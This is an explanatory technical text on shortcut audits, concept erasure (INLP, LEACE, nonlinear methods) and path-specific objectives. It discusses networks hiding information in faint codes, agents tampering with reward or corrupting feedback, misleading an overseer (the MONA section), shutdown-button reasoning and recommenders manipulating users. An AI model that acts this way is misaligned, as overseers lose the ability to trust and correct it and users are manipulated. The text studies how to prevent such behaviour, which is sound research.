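On real data, suitable penalties removed a colour shortcut from a task with handwritten digits. But when the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on words such as "not" also made the predictions worse.

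### Why changing one feature at a time can miss the problem

A common test of whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. This flip test can miss a shortcut when another shortcut supports the same prediction. In the car example, an image with both cues aligned has a margin of 4.5. Flipping the background lowers it to 0.5, and flipping the object lowers it to 1.5, so the classifier is right both times. An auditor who tried each change separately would conclude that neither cue mattered. Flipping both lowers the margin to −2.5, and the classifier gets the answer wrong.

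The test works better if some of the auditor's images already have other cues flipped, because one more flip can then change the model's decision. Such images become rare as the number of shortcuts grows. With eight independent shortcuts that each agree with the label 95% of the time, only about 6 images in 1,000 have three or more flipped.

In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, randomising any single one changed at most 1.3% of the ordinary network's predictions. A procedure that relied on flip tests found no shortcuts in three of five runs and left the network unchanged. Measuring how far the score moved, even when the decision stayed the same, revealed all eight in every run. After all eight were blocked, accuracy on the worst group was 71%.

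Some auditors, such as rejected applicants and outside researchers, can see only a model's decisions, so they can't measure the score. They can instead change several features at once. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with UrbanCars by replacing the background and removing the object in the same image. With two cues, this adds only one test, but eight cues have 255 possible combinations.

Both approaches can test only the cues that someone has thought to change. Alavi gave the score-based procedure edits for four of the eight shortcuts. Accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were flipped, as it had when Alavi chose the blocks by hand. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that such tests confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, but not that it uses relevant features.

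The edits also have to work. UrbanCars images were easy to edit because they consist of separate layers. Alavi's method reached 94% on the worst group with exact swaps of background and object, but 72% when an image generator made the edits. Across the bird and car images, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

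## Can the blocked information be erased from inside a model?

Editing the inputs works only for cues that someone has listed and can edit convincingly. Another approach removes the blocked information from inside the network. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and its later layers work from those numbers. If the numbers carry no information about a writer's race, nothing the later layers compute from them can depend on race, whichever words in the input revealed it.

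### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the protected attribute from the main network's representation. The main network learns both to do its own task and to make the adversary fail. If the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether the blocked information had been erased. They trained networks on at least 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the demographic attribute, such as race, was unrelated to the task and a random guess would be right half the time. An earlier model had guessed the race labels from the tweeter's location and choice of words. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze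 the representation and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from it.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy after ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy was within four percentage points of 50% in every case. In the sentiment task it was 49.0%, while the attacker did better with the same design and the same data. The attacker's accuracy was higher still, at 59.7%, on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

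A likely reason is that the main network only has to defeat the current adversary, and both keep changing during training. An attacker trained from scratch on a frozen representation has time to find the information that remains. Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the networks had removed race only from the tweets they were trained on, but attackers could recover it from those tweets too.

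Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Training with five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task. When the researchers made race and sentiment correlated, as they might be in real data, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% after training with the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% with larger ones.

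### Removing directions

Editing a finished representation is simpler than retraining the network. Researchers tried this on word embeddings, which give each word a position in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. Two well-known methods measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he". One set that position to zero for words that aren't inherently gendered. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could drop.

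Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the bias in the rest of the embedding. They took the 1,000 words that were originally most biased, leaving out words such as "mother", and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original bias of 88.9% of them for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

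After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". These nearby words act as proxies, much as an applicant's neighbourhood does in lending. The figures come from the most stereotyped words, so they probably overstate how easily someone could classify an ordinary word.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed finding the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

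1. Train a linear classifier, which adds up the numbers in the representation with a weight on each, to predict the attribute.
2. Flatten the representation along the direction that the classifier uses, so that this classifier becomes useless.
3. Train another classifier on what remains, and stop when none does better than chance.

Removing ten directions found in this way cut a linear classifier's accuracy on the gender of words to 54.4%. Removing ten directions chosen by people, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%.

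A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same embeddings. An auditor who tried only that classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

### What linear erasure guarantees

INLP can also remove a lot of unrelated information. *LEACE* (2023) used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions from the representation but still left some part-of-speech information behind. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions in a single calculation.

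LEACE relies on a theorem that no linear predictor of an attribute does better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. The proof of the "if" direction starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation. If every group has the same average representation, the predictor's average output is also the same for every group. The theorem applies to convex losses, which include the usual training losses for linear models. With such a loss, replacing a group's varied predictions with their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess can do at least as well as any linear predictor.

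To make the averages equal, LEACE changes each representation x to

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among linear edits that achieve the guarantee, this one moves the data least in mean squared distance.

Equal averages do not make the groups indistinguishable. Suppose each person's representation has only two numbers, x and y, and the members of groups A and B are spread evenly over these points:

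| | x = −1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | B | A |
| y = −1 | A | B |

Both groups average (0, 0), so every weighted sum of x and y has the same average in both, and LEACE would leave the data unchanged. But the product xy is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B. A small neural network can also separate the groups by computing the absolute value of x + y, which is 2 for A and 0 for B.

Even a linear rule can beat chance here if we measure accuracy instead of loss. The rule "A if x + y is above 1, otherwise B" is right at three of the four points. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because a constant prediction of 50% minimises its loss.

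### Erased overall, visible within groups

Equal averages across a population can hide differences within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that a dataset could be guarded for gender overall but still allow gender to be recovered among the nurses.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of leak is unavoidable if the attribute is associated with the task and the erased representation still carries a linear signal about the task. Its medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

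Suppose a diagnostic score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. If 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, the two groups average 0.88 and 0.11. To close this gap while keeping patients with and without a collapsed lung one unit apart within each group, erasure must make the score average 0.77 lower for patients with a tube than for patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score as evidence of a tube.

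Diagnosis also gets worse, because the gap between a sick patient with a tube and a healthy patient without one shrinks from 1 to 0.23. About 39% of pairings of a sick patient with a healthy one are of this kind.

He and colleagues report that after LEACE, an attack using only the X-ray embeddings was worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis. The embeddings would have passed a standard audit, yet tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalises the average embeddings of patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis, and leaves in whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about tubes. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, while leakage within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so the reported gain is more in diagnosis than in privacy.

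A stronger eraser doesn't remove the conflict. In the four-point example, y alone is unrelated to group, so an attacker who saw only a representation consisting of y would learn nothing about group. But if x is the task label, anyone who knows x can combine it with y to work out the group.

### Nonlinear erasure

Recent methods do much better against nonlinear attackers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence that, in theory, is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. They tested the resulting representations with several nonlinear attackers and reported the accuracy of the best one. Across three text datasets, attackers scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance against the best earlier methods and close to chance against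 their method, Obliviator.

Erasure can reduce accuracy on the model's main task, though. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compared methods on a set of online biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession without revealing their gender. When attackers could predict gender from the erased BERT embeddings only at near-chance accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% if it could use profession labels during erasure. Simai and colleagues' own method kept about 74%. Earlier studies had measured 79% to 81% on BERT embeddings before any erasure.

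One method trains an encoder to produce an erased representation and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from it. The decoder also receives the person's gender, so the erased representation doesn't need to carry it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence on gender. If the decoder rebuilds the embedding perfectly and the erased representation is independent of gender, then provably no attacker can recover gender from that representation, and no other information is lost.

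The first half of that conclusion follows directly from assuming independence, which training on finite data can't guarantee. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, but profession isn't, since some professions in the biographies have far more women than others. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases it's impossible to erase gender perfectly and also preserve everything worth keeping, though small departures from independence did only a little damage in their simulations.

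These results show that, at least on the standard benchmarks, a nonlinear attacker doesn't always do well after erasure, but they don't rule out a successful attacker. *LEACE* points out that a representation could in principle contain an attribute in encrypted form, which no practical attacker could read or eraser find. Akbari and colleagues' measure likewise assumes that any dependence is reasonably smooth.

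### Information in faint patterns and soft values

Ordinary training can produce codes that people don't notice. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an image-translation system trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another had to recover the photograph from the map. A realistic map omits much of the photograph's detail, but the first network encoded that detail in the map as a nearly imperceptible high-frequency pattern. Training rewarded accurate recovery, and the pattern made that possible while the map still looked realistic.

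Most of the methods above edit a network that has finished training. If training continues with the eraser in place, the network may learn to encode the attribute in a form the eraser misses. *LEACE* leaves open whether this would happen.

Concept bottleneck models, which are designed to block everything except a list of named concepts, have a similar problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a design in which one part of the model predicts the concepts from the input and another predicts the label from those concepts alone. For example, a model might have to use only concepts such as "young" to judge whether a photograph shows a man.

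The predicted concepts are usually soft values between 0 and 1, which can carry information besides the concept itself. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the value for "young", because the name helped it predict "male". It could do this by giving young people 0.9 if the team's name appears and 0.8 if it doesn't. Both values mean "young", so the concept looks accurate, but the next part of the model can use the difference between them.

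Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes this code, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that weaker leakage still occurs. Information can leak through the model's mistakes, for example if it calls a borderline person "young" more often when the team's name appears.

Researchers measure leakage as the extra information about the label that a predicted concept carries compared with the true concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports values for four designs: 0.052 for the standard one, 0.098 for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by several numbers instead of one, 0.108 for a probabilistic design, and 0.002 for an energy-based one. But the energy-based model predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so it could do so without extra information in them. The figures come from a single training run, so small differences between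 designs may not be reliable.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the choice of concepts limits how accurate and interpretable a model can be at once. If the listed concepts don't determine the label, extra information improves the predictions, so training will favour using it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models are designed to let information bypass the concepts, and that preventing this can make predictions substantially worse. Allowing the bypass for the sake of accuracy is reasonable if the concepts are there to help explain a prediction, but not if they are meant to keep a protected attribute out.

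### Information that is present and information that is used

An attacker's success shows that a representation contains an attribute, but not that the model uses it. For example, Elazar and Goldberg's attackers recovered race from a sentiment classifier, even though race did not help predict sentiment in the balanced data. The same distinction came up in the debate over race in medical images.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by erasing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised its average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older linear eraser raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also damaged other information, so a researcher using it would have overestimated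 how much the model relied on parts of speech. The test can also underestimate reliance if the model uses a nonlinear copy of the concept that the eraser leaves behind.

Linear classifiers recover parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers, but erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer 11.

Information that a model doesn't use today may also matter after retraining. On the biographies, *LEACE* measured how much more often the profession classifier recognised, say, a male surgeon than a female one. Erasing gender cut the typical gap across professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose back to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. The eraser had equalised the average embeddings of men and women overall, but not among surgeons.

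Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP within one randomly chosen profession at a time. This cut the gap on BERT embeddings from 0.184 to 0.095, but it also lowered profession accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap may have shrunk partly because INLP erased gender within professions and partly because training 300 classifiers in turn removed so many directions.

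## How can an agent be trained to ignore one path to its reward?

Deletion, causal correction and erasure all try to keep information from reaching a decision. An agent that acts on the world poses a different problem, because its decisions can change the variable the designer wants to protect. A recommender can change users' opinions even if it has no data on those opinions. The designer therefore wants to stop the agent from earning reward through the protected variable, while leaving it free to earn reward in other ways.

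### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions, which the agent chooses, and some as utilities, which it tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. The decision affects their scores directly, and also indirectly by changing how many students attend. Illness affects attendance too, but she has no influence over it. Suppose attendance is 80% if the lecture is not online and 50% if it is, and that

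average score = 50 + 0.3 × attendance + 10 if the lecture is online.

The average score is then 74 without the online version and 75 with it, so she puts the lecture online.

We can test whether the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance by splitting her decision into two copies, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. One copy affects the world only through attendance, and the other affects it in every other way. If the lecture is online but attendance is what it would have been if it weren't, the average score is 50 + 24 + 10 = 84. This differs from 75, so she has an incentive to control attendance.

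Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X in the same way. It exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here X_d is the value that X would have if the agent chose d, and U(X_d) is the utility if X had that value but the agent otherwise acted as usual. Both averages are conditional on what the agent has observed. The definition requires a difference rather than an improvement, because an agent that already controls X well would lose utility if X had a different value.

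The graphical test, which checks for a directed path from the decision through X to the utility, follows from this definition. If the decision can't affect X, then X_d is the same as X. If X can't affect the utility, replacing X with X_d changes nothing the agent cares about. Either way the two averages are equal, so without a path there is no incentive. If there is a path, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create an incentive, but the actual numbers may not.

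The lecturer would benefit if fewer students were ill, but she has no instrumental control incentive on illness because the diagram has no path from her decision to it. An older definition did not take into account what the agent could achieve. Carey and colleagues point out that, under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

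### Scoring an action as if the delicate variable had not changed

A designer can remove the incentive by breaking the path before or after the protected variable. Scoring a recommender by its users' original opinions breaks the path after the variable. Farquhar and colleagues instead break it before the variable, by leaving the agent's influence on the variable out of the calculation that scores its actions. The agent may still affect the variable in the real world, but that effect doesn't count toward its score.

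This method is meant for delicate state, such as people's opinions. The price of an asset is also delicate, because a trading agent that deliberately moved it might be breaking the law. So is the code that computes the agent's own reward, since an agent that rewrote the code could also remove the penalty for rewriting it. Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward function isn't enough, because an agent rewarded only for clicks may still change people's opinions to get more of them.

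The method scores an action in four steps:

1. Choose a default action, ā.
2. Predict how the delicate state, Z, would develop if the agent took the default action.
3. Simulate the action under consideration, a, and everything that follows from it, but make Z follow the prediction from step 2.
4. Add up the rewards in the simulation.

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. In symbols, an ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z_a is the delicate state that results from its own action. An agent with a path-specific objective maximises

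E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is the delicate state that would have resulted from the default. Both formulas assume that the agent will follow a particular policy after this action. Strictly, the path-specific effect of an action is this score minus the score of the default action, but subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which is highest.

Compared with the default of not putting the lecture online, putting it online raises the average score by one point, because it adds 10 points through the direct path and subtracts 9 through attendance. An agent with a path-specific objective that excluded attendance would count only the gain of 10.

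Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to predict the delicate state. The last column gives the versions they used in a simulated recommender:

| Method | Prediction | For a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a policy that the designer trusts | Opinions after random posts |
| State baseline | A rule for how the state usually develops | The user comes to like their favourite topic slightly more at each step |
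| Fixed state | No change | Opinions as they were at the start |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires simulating the whole system. The state baseline requires only knowledge of how the delicate state tends to change, and the fixed state requires only a record of its value. With any of these methods, the prediction must not depend on the agent's action or on anything the action affects. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by changing the prediction, and the incentive would return.

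### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long route or a short one, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
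| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent earns a reward of 10 by barging and then taking the short way. The person's position lies on a directed path from barging to the reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that position.

If we treat the person's position as delicate and use the fixed-state method, the agent scores its first action in a simulation that keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does. Barging therefore doesn't open the short way, and the agent does best by taking the long way for a reward of 1.

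The payoffs in the table don't quite guarantee this choice. In the simulation, the agent could also barge, find the path still blocked, and then take the long way for the same total of 1. A small penalty for delay is enough to break the tie, but the tie shows that the objective doesn't penalize pushing people into rivers. It only removes the benefit. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a broader term, impact incentive, for an agent's tendency to influence a variable either to gain utility or as a side effect. A path-specific objective addresses only the influence that the agent exerts to gain utility.

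In such a simple world, the designer could penalise barging. With a penalty of 11, barging and then taking the short way would earn −1, so a standard agent would take the long way too. The path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty. With this objective, a lower reward can be a sign of success. The agent earns 1 instead of 10 because the reward never included the person's interests.

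Suppose the person falls into the river by accident. When the agent makes its next decision, the current position is "river", so the simulation keeps the person there. The short way scores 10 and the long way scores 1, so the agent takes the short way. The method cut the link from the agent's action to the person's position, but the position still affects the reward, so the agent still responds to changes it did not seek.

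Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by mistake. It earned an average reward of 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 each time it barged. Once the person is in the river, the total after the penalty is −1 for the short way and −10 for the long way, so avoiding the short way would lose reward without helping the person.

This flexibility depends on updating the fixed value at each step. If the designer instead froze the person's position at the start of the journey, the agent would take the long way even after an accident.

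The choice of default also matters. Suppose the policy baseline picks one of the three actions at random. That policy barges a third of the time, so the agent predicts a one-in-three chance that the person will be in the river at the next step, regardless of what it does now. If it waits one step, then takes the short way if open and the long way otherwise, it expects to score (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4, compared with 1 for taking the long way immediately. It can wait by trying the blocked short way or by barging, and it expects the same score from both, so it might barge after all. Likewise, a random policy is a reasonable default for a recommender only if random posts are harmless.

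### Cats and pandas

In a comment on *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, Holtman gives an example of how the method changes what a recommender shows. The recommender chooses a sequence of five posts. A user who clicks on a post sees the next one, and a user who doesn't click leaves the site. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a panda post. But anyone who clicks on one panda post comes to like pandas and clicks on every panda post after that.

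With five cat posts, the expected number of clicks is

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97.

With five panda posts, 40% of users click on the first and then on the other four, so the expected number of clicks per user is 0.4 × 5 = 2. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore shows panda posts.

If the recommender instead scores each sequence by the user's original opinions, the chance of a click on a panda post stays at 40% throughout. The expected number of clicks is then

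0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024 ≈ 0.66.

This is lower than for cats, so the recommender shows cats. Holtman describes the result as a kind of myopia, in which the agent does less to change opinions than would maximise clicks. The platform loses about half of the clicks it could have had.

As with the person in the river, the recommendation changes if the user comes to like pandas for some other reason. Suppose the recommender shows a panda post by chance, the user clicks it, and the recommender updates its record of the user's opinions. With four posts left, it now expects 4 clicks from showing pandas and about 0.94 from showing cats. Using the short way does no further harm to someone who is already in the river. It is less clear that a recommender should be free to exploit an opinion it changed by accident, especially if more posts on the same topic would strengthen that opinion.

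This method depends on predicting what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. Suppose the platform estimates this from the logs of 100 users who were offered the five panda posts. All 100 saw the first link and 40 clicked. Those 40 saw the other four links and clicked on all of them. The logs contain 260 views and 200 clicks, a click rate of 77%. This rate includes clicks that users made after their opinions had changed, so a recommender that used it would choose pandas over cats, even though its score no longer depends on how it changes anyone's opinions.

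Everitt and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest training the prediction model on posts that the platform offers individually, which would give the correct figure of 40% in the example. Holtman agrees that learning from one post per user would work, but points out that it severely limits the training data and may make the recommendations much worse. A platform could combine data from similar users, but that makes it hard to separate the opinions people arrived with from those they acquired on the site.

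### Earlier versions of the idea

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an early version of this objective and credited the idea to Chris Olah. Taylor's agent chooses an action A that affects an outcome C, and should ignore any effect that passes through B. There is no separate default policy, because the agent's own policy serves as the default. To compare a possible policy d′ with the agent's policy d, the calculation is

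v_d(d′) = E[U(C)],

where B results from an action drawn from d, and C results from that value of B together with a separate action drawn from d′. Policy d is optimal if no other policy scores higher than d itself.

This definition is circular, since the default changes whenever the policy does. Taylor proves that a solution always exists, but it may require the agent to act at random. A commenter gives the example of an agent that outputs 0 or 1 and earns a point if its output differs from an opponent's. The opponent sees the agent's output and copies it, so the agent always earns zero. If the agent always output 0, the calculation would hold the opponent's output at 0, so 1 would score higher. The reverse would happen if the agent always output 1. Only tossing a fair coin is stable, and it gives the agent a calculated score of 0.5 but a real score of zero.

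Another comment gives an example in which the agent loses reward by ignoring evidence about the blocked variable. The agent sees a coin land heads or tails, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone will press a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. Making paperclips after heads and staples after tails would earn 2.5 on average. But Taylor's calculation draws a new value for the button, independent of the coin the agent saw. Paperclips then score 1.5 and staples 1 whichever way the coin landed, so the agent always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average.

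One reader replied that this was the intended result, because the coin matters only through the button. The commenter answered that an agent facing shutdown should be able to respond to signs that people are about to press the button, as long as it doesn't try to influence whether they do. Farquhar and colleagues' version allows this because it predicts the delicate state from the current situation, so if that situation includes the coin, the agent makes the right object each time.

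Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals also amount to choosing a default value for some delicate variable:

| Proposal | Delicate variable | Value used to score an action |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual rewards | The reward function | What it would have been under a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces feedback | What results from a separate action drawn from the agent's policy |
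| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A model learned earlier and then frozen |
| Current reward function optimisation | The reward function | The present one, even when judging future states |

Counterfactual rewards are for agents that could tamper with their reward function or the process by which they learn it. The agent receives the reward that the untouched function would have given, so it gains nothing by altering the function.

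In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, which it draws separately from the same policy. Suppose the action it takes corrupts the feedback, so that everything gets a high rating. The inflated rating then goes to the other action and doesn't specifically reinforce the one that caused the corruption.

*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, breaks the path at a different point. It scores each action by the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, leaving out later rewards. The paper uses the graphical test to prove that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them.

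In the barging example, the long way gives an immediate reward of 1 and barging gives none, so this agent would take the long way unless the overseer approved of barging. The designer doesn't have to decide which variables are delicate or predict how they would develop. But the method blocks harmless long-term plans along with harmful ones, and the overseer has to judge which actions are worth taking for their long-term effects. The same theorem shows that the agent has a control incentive on the current state and on the approval itself, so it could still benefit from misleading the overseer within a single step.

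### What the designer has to know

A path-specific objective requires a causal graph, and its guarantee covers only the routes in that graph. Someone must also decide how to divide the world into variables and which of them are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call the second choice a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender example, they protected users' preferences but let the system build users' loyalty to the platform, because they assumed that earning loyalty through good service is fine. Even with no incentive to influence the delicate state, the agent is safe only if that state is stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it.

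The designer must be able to observe at least part of the delicate state. This is easy for a person's position on a path and hard for their beliefs.

Even perfect observation may not be enough to calculate the score. The formula depends on what would happen if the agent took one action while the delicate state developed as if it had taken another, and nobody can observe both in the same case. This is a problem when the action affects a variable that influences the reward both directly and through the delicate state.

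Suppose a sensational post and an ordinary post each keep half of all users on a site for an hour. All users who stay become angry, and no others do. Users click on an advert only if they have both stayed and become angry. In an experiment that assigns posts at random, half of users click on the advert whichever post they see. To score the sensational post with the ordinary one as the default, the designer needs to know what share of users would stay after seeing the sensational post and would also have become angry after seeing the ordinary one. That share is 50% if both posts keep the same users and zero if they keep opposite halves. The experiment gives the same results in both cases, because each user sees only one post.

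Farquhar and colleagues therefore state that, apart from effects over a single time step, these path-specific effects can't be identified from experiments. In a simulator, the designer can measure them by running the same simulated user twice, once with each post. Outside a simulator, the designer has to make an assumption, such as that a user's responses to the two posts are independent. Under that assumption, the answer in the example is 25%. Without it, the experiment shows only that the answer is between zero and 50%.

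A wrong estimate doesn't bring the incentive back, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. The agent may make poor choices because its simulation is inaccurate, but it still can't raise its score by changing the delicate state.

The graphical test for incentives is also limited because it applies to one decision and treats the rest of the system as fixed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a learning system in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score. In the diagram, this score depends directly on the action and not on the state of the world, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, which does depend on the state, so after training the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

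They suggest relying on the single-decision test only when no other part of the system adapts to the change being considered. A recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks could fail this condition if the platform kept retraining the prediction model on users' latest clicks. Posts that made users easier to please would raise the model's later predictions, so the recommender would again score higher by changing users' opinions.

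## Can an agent change a variable it has no incentive to control?

An agent with a path-specific objective can still change a delicate variable as a side effect. In *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman describe a worse possibility, in which an agent that should ignore its effect on a variable learns to act exactly as it would if it were manipulating that variable on purpose.

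### The matchmaker

Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that earns money when players buy weapons. A program picks each new player's first opponent. It can raise sales by picking a stronger player with an expensive weapon, because the new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one too. They cite a patent for this kind of matchmaking.

Suppose the game sells a longsword for 5 and a flashier sword for 20. They work equally well, and new players know this. The matchmaker can choose between two equally strong opponents, one with each sword. A player who loses to the longsword still thinks the swords are equally good, so they buy the cheaper one. A player who loses to the flashy sword decides it must be better and pays 20 for it.

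The designer doesn't want the matchmaker to be rewarded for changing how players rank the weapons. Carey and colleagues proposed a remedy for recommenders that also works here. The matchmaker scores each opponent by what the player would spend if they still had their original ranking but everything else were as it is after the match.

"Everything else" includes what the player has learned about the game. Both opponents teach the player that swords are useful, so this knowledge doesn't depend on which one the matchmaker picks. Players who lost to the longsword have this knowledge and the original ranking, and the matchmaker has already seen them spend 5. It therefore predicts that the player will spend 5 with either opponent, and has no reason to prefer the flashy sword.

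The agent also has no reason to avoid the flashy sword. Armstrong and Gorman note that methods like this often still allow the bad policy and only remove part of the incentive to choose it.

### When ranking and knowledge change together

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which also costs 20 and is no better than the longsword. Players learn how to use a weapon by watching a stronger player fight with it, so the choice of opponent now affects their knowledge as well as their ranking:

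| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking afterwards | Player's knowledge afterwards | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Weapons are equal | How to use a sword | 5 |
| Mace | Mace is better | How to use a mace | 20 |

To score the opponent with the mace, the matchmaker has to predict the spending of a player who has learned to use a mace but still thinks the weapons are equal. Its data include no such player, and two rules fit the data equally well. The rule that spending depends on the ranking predicts 5, while the rule that spending depends on knowledge predicts 20. A matchmaker that has learned the second rule will pick the mace. Restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction, because it uses knowledge as a proxy for the ranking.

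Many models between these two also fit. Let R be 1 if the player thinks the mace is better and 0 otherwise, and let K be 1 if the player knows how to use a mace and 0 otherwise. For any weight w between 0 and 1,

spending = 5 + 15[wR + (1 − w)K]

matches both rows of the table. Setting R to its original value of 0 gives a score of 5 for the longsword and 5 + 15(1 − w) for the mace. A model that splits the weight equally scores the mace at 12.5, so the matchmaker still picks it. The preference disappears only if all the weight is on the ranking.

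Armstrong and Gorman argue that this problem is general. A model that had no data on rankings would learn to associate high spending with the knowledge players gain from a manipulative match. Adding the ranking to the model and then holding it fixed may weaken that association, but there is usually no reason for it to vanish.

The same problem can occur with inputs. In the retirement example, Pope and Sydnor's correction could separate age from experience only because the two were not perfectly correlated. Ranking and knowledge always change together in the table, so no amount of data like this can separate them.

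Real data would include some exceptions, but these may mislead. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose 10,000 players lose to the mace and only 30 of them, all such artists, keep their original ranking. The matchmaker could then base its prediction for all 10,000 on those artists, and would again expect the players to spend 20.

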